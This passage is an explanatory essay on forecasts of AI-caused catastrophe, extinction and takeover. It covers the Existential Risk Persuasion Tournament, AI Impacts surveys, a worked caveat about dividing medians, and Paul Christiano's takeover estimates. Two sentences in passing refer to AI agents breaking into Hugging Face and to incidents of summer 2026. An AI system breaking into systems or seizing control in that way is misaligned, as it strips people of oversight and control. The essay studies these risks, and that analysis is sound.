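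RAND had run 52 sessions of such exercises by October 2025, using nine scenarios, according to Girven, who works on the project. In 2026, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues published the results of one exercise, Viral Uplift, in another report titled *Infinite Potential*. Viral Uplift concerns biological threats instead of a rogue AI, but it also led to calls for earlier warning, in this case through closer monitoring of disease and of the spread of dangerous capabilities.

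### How often a catastrophe might end in extinction

The best-known attempt to forecast such disasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction. They worked in teams and could win money for accurate forecasts.

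You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives each group's median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction caused by AI before 2100. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000.

| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction divided by catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3.9% | about one third |
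| Superforecasters | just over 2% | 0.38% | about one sixth |

The last column is a rough guide to how likely each group thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction. For a single forecaster, the division would give the probability of extinction if a catastrophe occurred, as long as every extinction also counted as a catastrophe. It is unreliable for medians because the forecaster with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the other. The next table shows this with three invented forecasters.

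| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction divided by catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 4% | 80% |
| B | 12% | 1% | 8% |
| C | 30% | 27% | 90% |
| Median | 12% | 4% | 80% |

Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives one third, as it did for the real experts, but none of the three forecasters in this example believes anything close to that. The typical forecaster expects 80% of catastrophes to end in extinction. The medians would be the same if the three had answered 8% for catastrophe and 4% for extinction, 12% and 0.5%, and 50% and 5%, but the typical forecaster would then expect only 10% of catastrophes to end in extinction.

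In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem when it estimated how much of the total risk of catastrophe comes from AI. It calculated AI's share from each person's forecasts and then took the median of those shares. The same method would show how likely the tournament's forecasters thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction.

Even a true conditional forecast of survival would not be a forecast of recovery, because people could survive a catastrophe and never regain control. If the experts' medians were one person's forecast, that person would expect about two thirds of catastrophes to leave survivors. If the survivors regained control only half the time, about two thirds of all catastrophes would still be irreversible. The tournament's definition of a catastrophe also leaves out a takeover that kills few people, but it includes wars and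 engineered diseases in which people used AI as a tool. Survivors might recover from those more easily because no AI would be trying to stop them.

### Disagreement and accuracy

The organisers hoped that debate would bring experts and superforecasters closer to agreement, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that it mostly didn't. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together people who were sceptical of AI risk and people worried about it, whose forecasts of an existential catastrophe differed by roughly 20 percentage points. It looked for questions whose answers might narrow that gap, but expected the answer to one of the most promising to narrow it by only about one point.

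The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave a 40% chance. Much of their disagreement may therefore be about how soon people will face the danger and how severe it will be.

On the 38 shorter-term tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve on several standard tests, superforecasters more so than experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This is a reason not to trust the superforecasters' lower estimates of AI risk simply because they are good forecasters. Those estimates could still be right, since someone could misjudge how fast AI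 improves and correctly predict that people will keep control of it.

### Newer surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, asks AI researchers how likely it is that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This question is closer to irreversible failure than the tournament's, because it also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% in the newest results, published in September 2026. The researchers answered in December 2024, long before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

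The median had been 5% a year earlier, but opinion probably changed less than this suggests, because the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can double the median. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in the newest survey, 51% of respondents answered at least 10%. If one or two in every hundred had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been below 10%.

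Wording also affects the answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that in 2023 one version of the question produced a median of 10%, while the others produced 5%. The 10% version asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI. Its median was higher than that of the general question, which different researchers answered, even though such disasters can't be more likely than AI disasters of every kind.

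Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded, and the survey probably included too few from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Many of those who do respond may know little about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts had limited exposure to its basic ideas.

Other surveys have asked about different outcomes, as the table shows.

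| Survey | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, answers from December 2024 | extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May and June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100, if AI improves rapidly | 10% |
| The same survey | the same outcome, if AI improves slowly | 2% |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026 | AI kills over a million people or costs over $100 billion within five years, without more safeguards | 10% |

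NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports the MIT figure, which comes from more than 270 experts. Getting the same number from three such different questions is suspicious. Causing $100 billion of damage should be much easier than ending human control of the future, though the MIT experts considered a much shorter period. People may choose 10% to mean "unlikely but serious" without carefully comparing the outcomes. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and also got 10%, but the models learned from much of the same writing, so their answers are not independent.

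The Forecasting Research Institute also learned why its panel disagreed. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to persuade governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. They were counting on people to learn from failures they survive, a possibility Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about. Both optimists and pessimists thought rapid progress would increase the danger by leaving less time to adapt.

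Surveys that ask people what worries them most give a different impression. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that researchers worry mainly about more immediate social problems. According to Portfolio, only 3% of the more than 4,000 researchers in that survey named existential risk as their main concern. But someone could name a different main concern and still think extinction has a 10% chance of happening.

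Who is asked matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending an event on the subject at Harvard University, using a version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

The incidents of summer 2026 may have changed some minds. In the first nine days of October, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether a self-improving AI system could become a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. The sample is small, and "major risk" could mean something much less severe than extinction.

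### Christiano's coin flip

Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In his November lectures, published by Christiano and Wiblin, he compared the chance of an AI takeover to a coin flip, but only if developers build AI as quickly as they can and in the easiest way. He hopes they will be more careful and that the real probability is much lower, though he still considers the risk exceptionally high with realistic government policies.

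He gave no deadline for the coin flip. Separately, he said the risk of a takeover within three years was high, and meaningful even within six to twelve months. He also said any figure was somebody's subjective opinion, because he had no mathematical model or set of similar past events from which to calculate one. His estimate carries weight because he has studied the problem for many years and has often argued against more pessimistic researchers, but it is still one person's judgement.

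Christiano thinks many people would probably die during a takeover or soon afterwards, and that any survivors would no longer govern themselves. In 2023, he estimated a 22% chance of a takeover and an 11% chance of a takeover that kills most people. Both estimates are his, so dividing them shows that he expected, at the time, about half of takeovers to leave most people alive.

He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. That is more than twice his figure for a takeover because it includes other causes, such as a more destructive war.

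None of these surveys includes a forecast of whether AI will solve alignment, or of whether people would regain control after losing it. Both questions would be hard to score because forecasters would first have to agree on what counts as a solution and on how long people must stay in control before the danger has passed. Researchers could begin by asking each forecaster how likely a takeover is, how likely people would be to survive it, and how likely the survivors would be to regain control within, say, fifty years.
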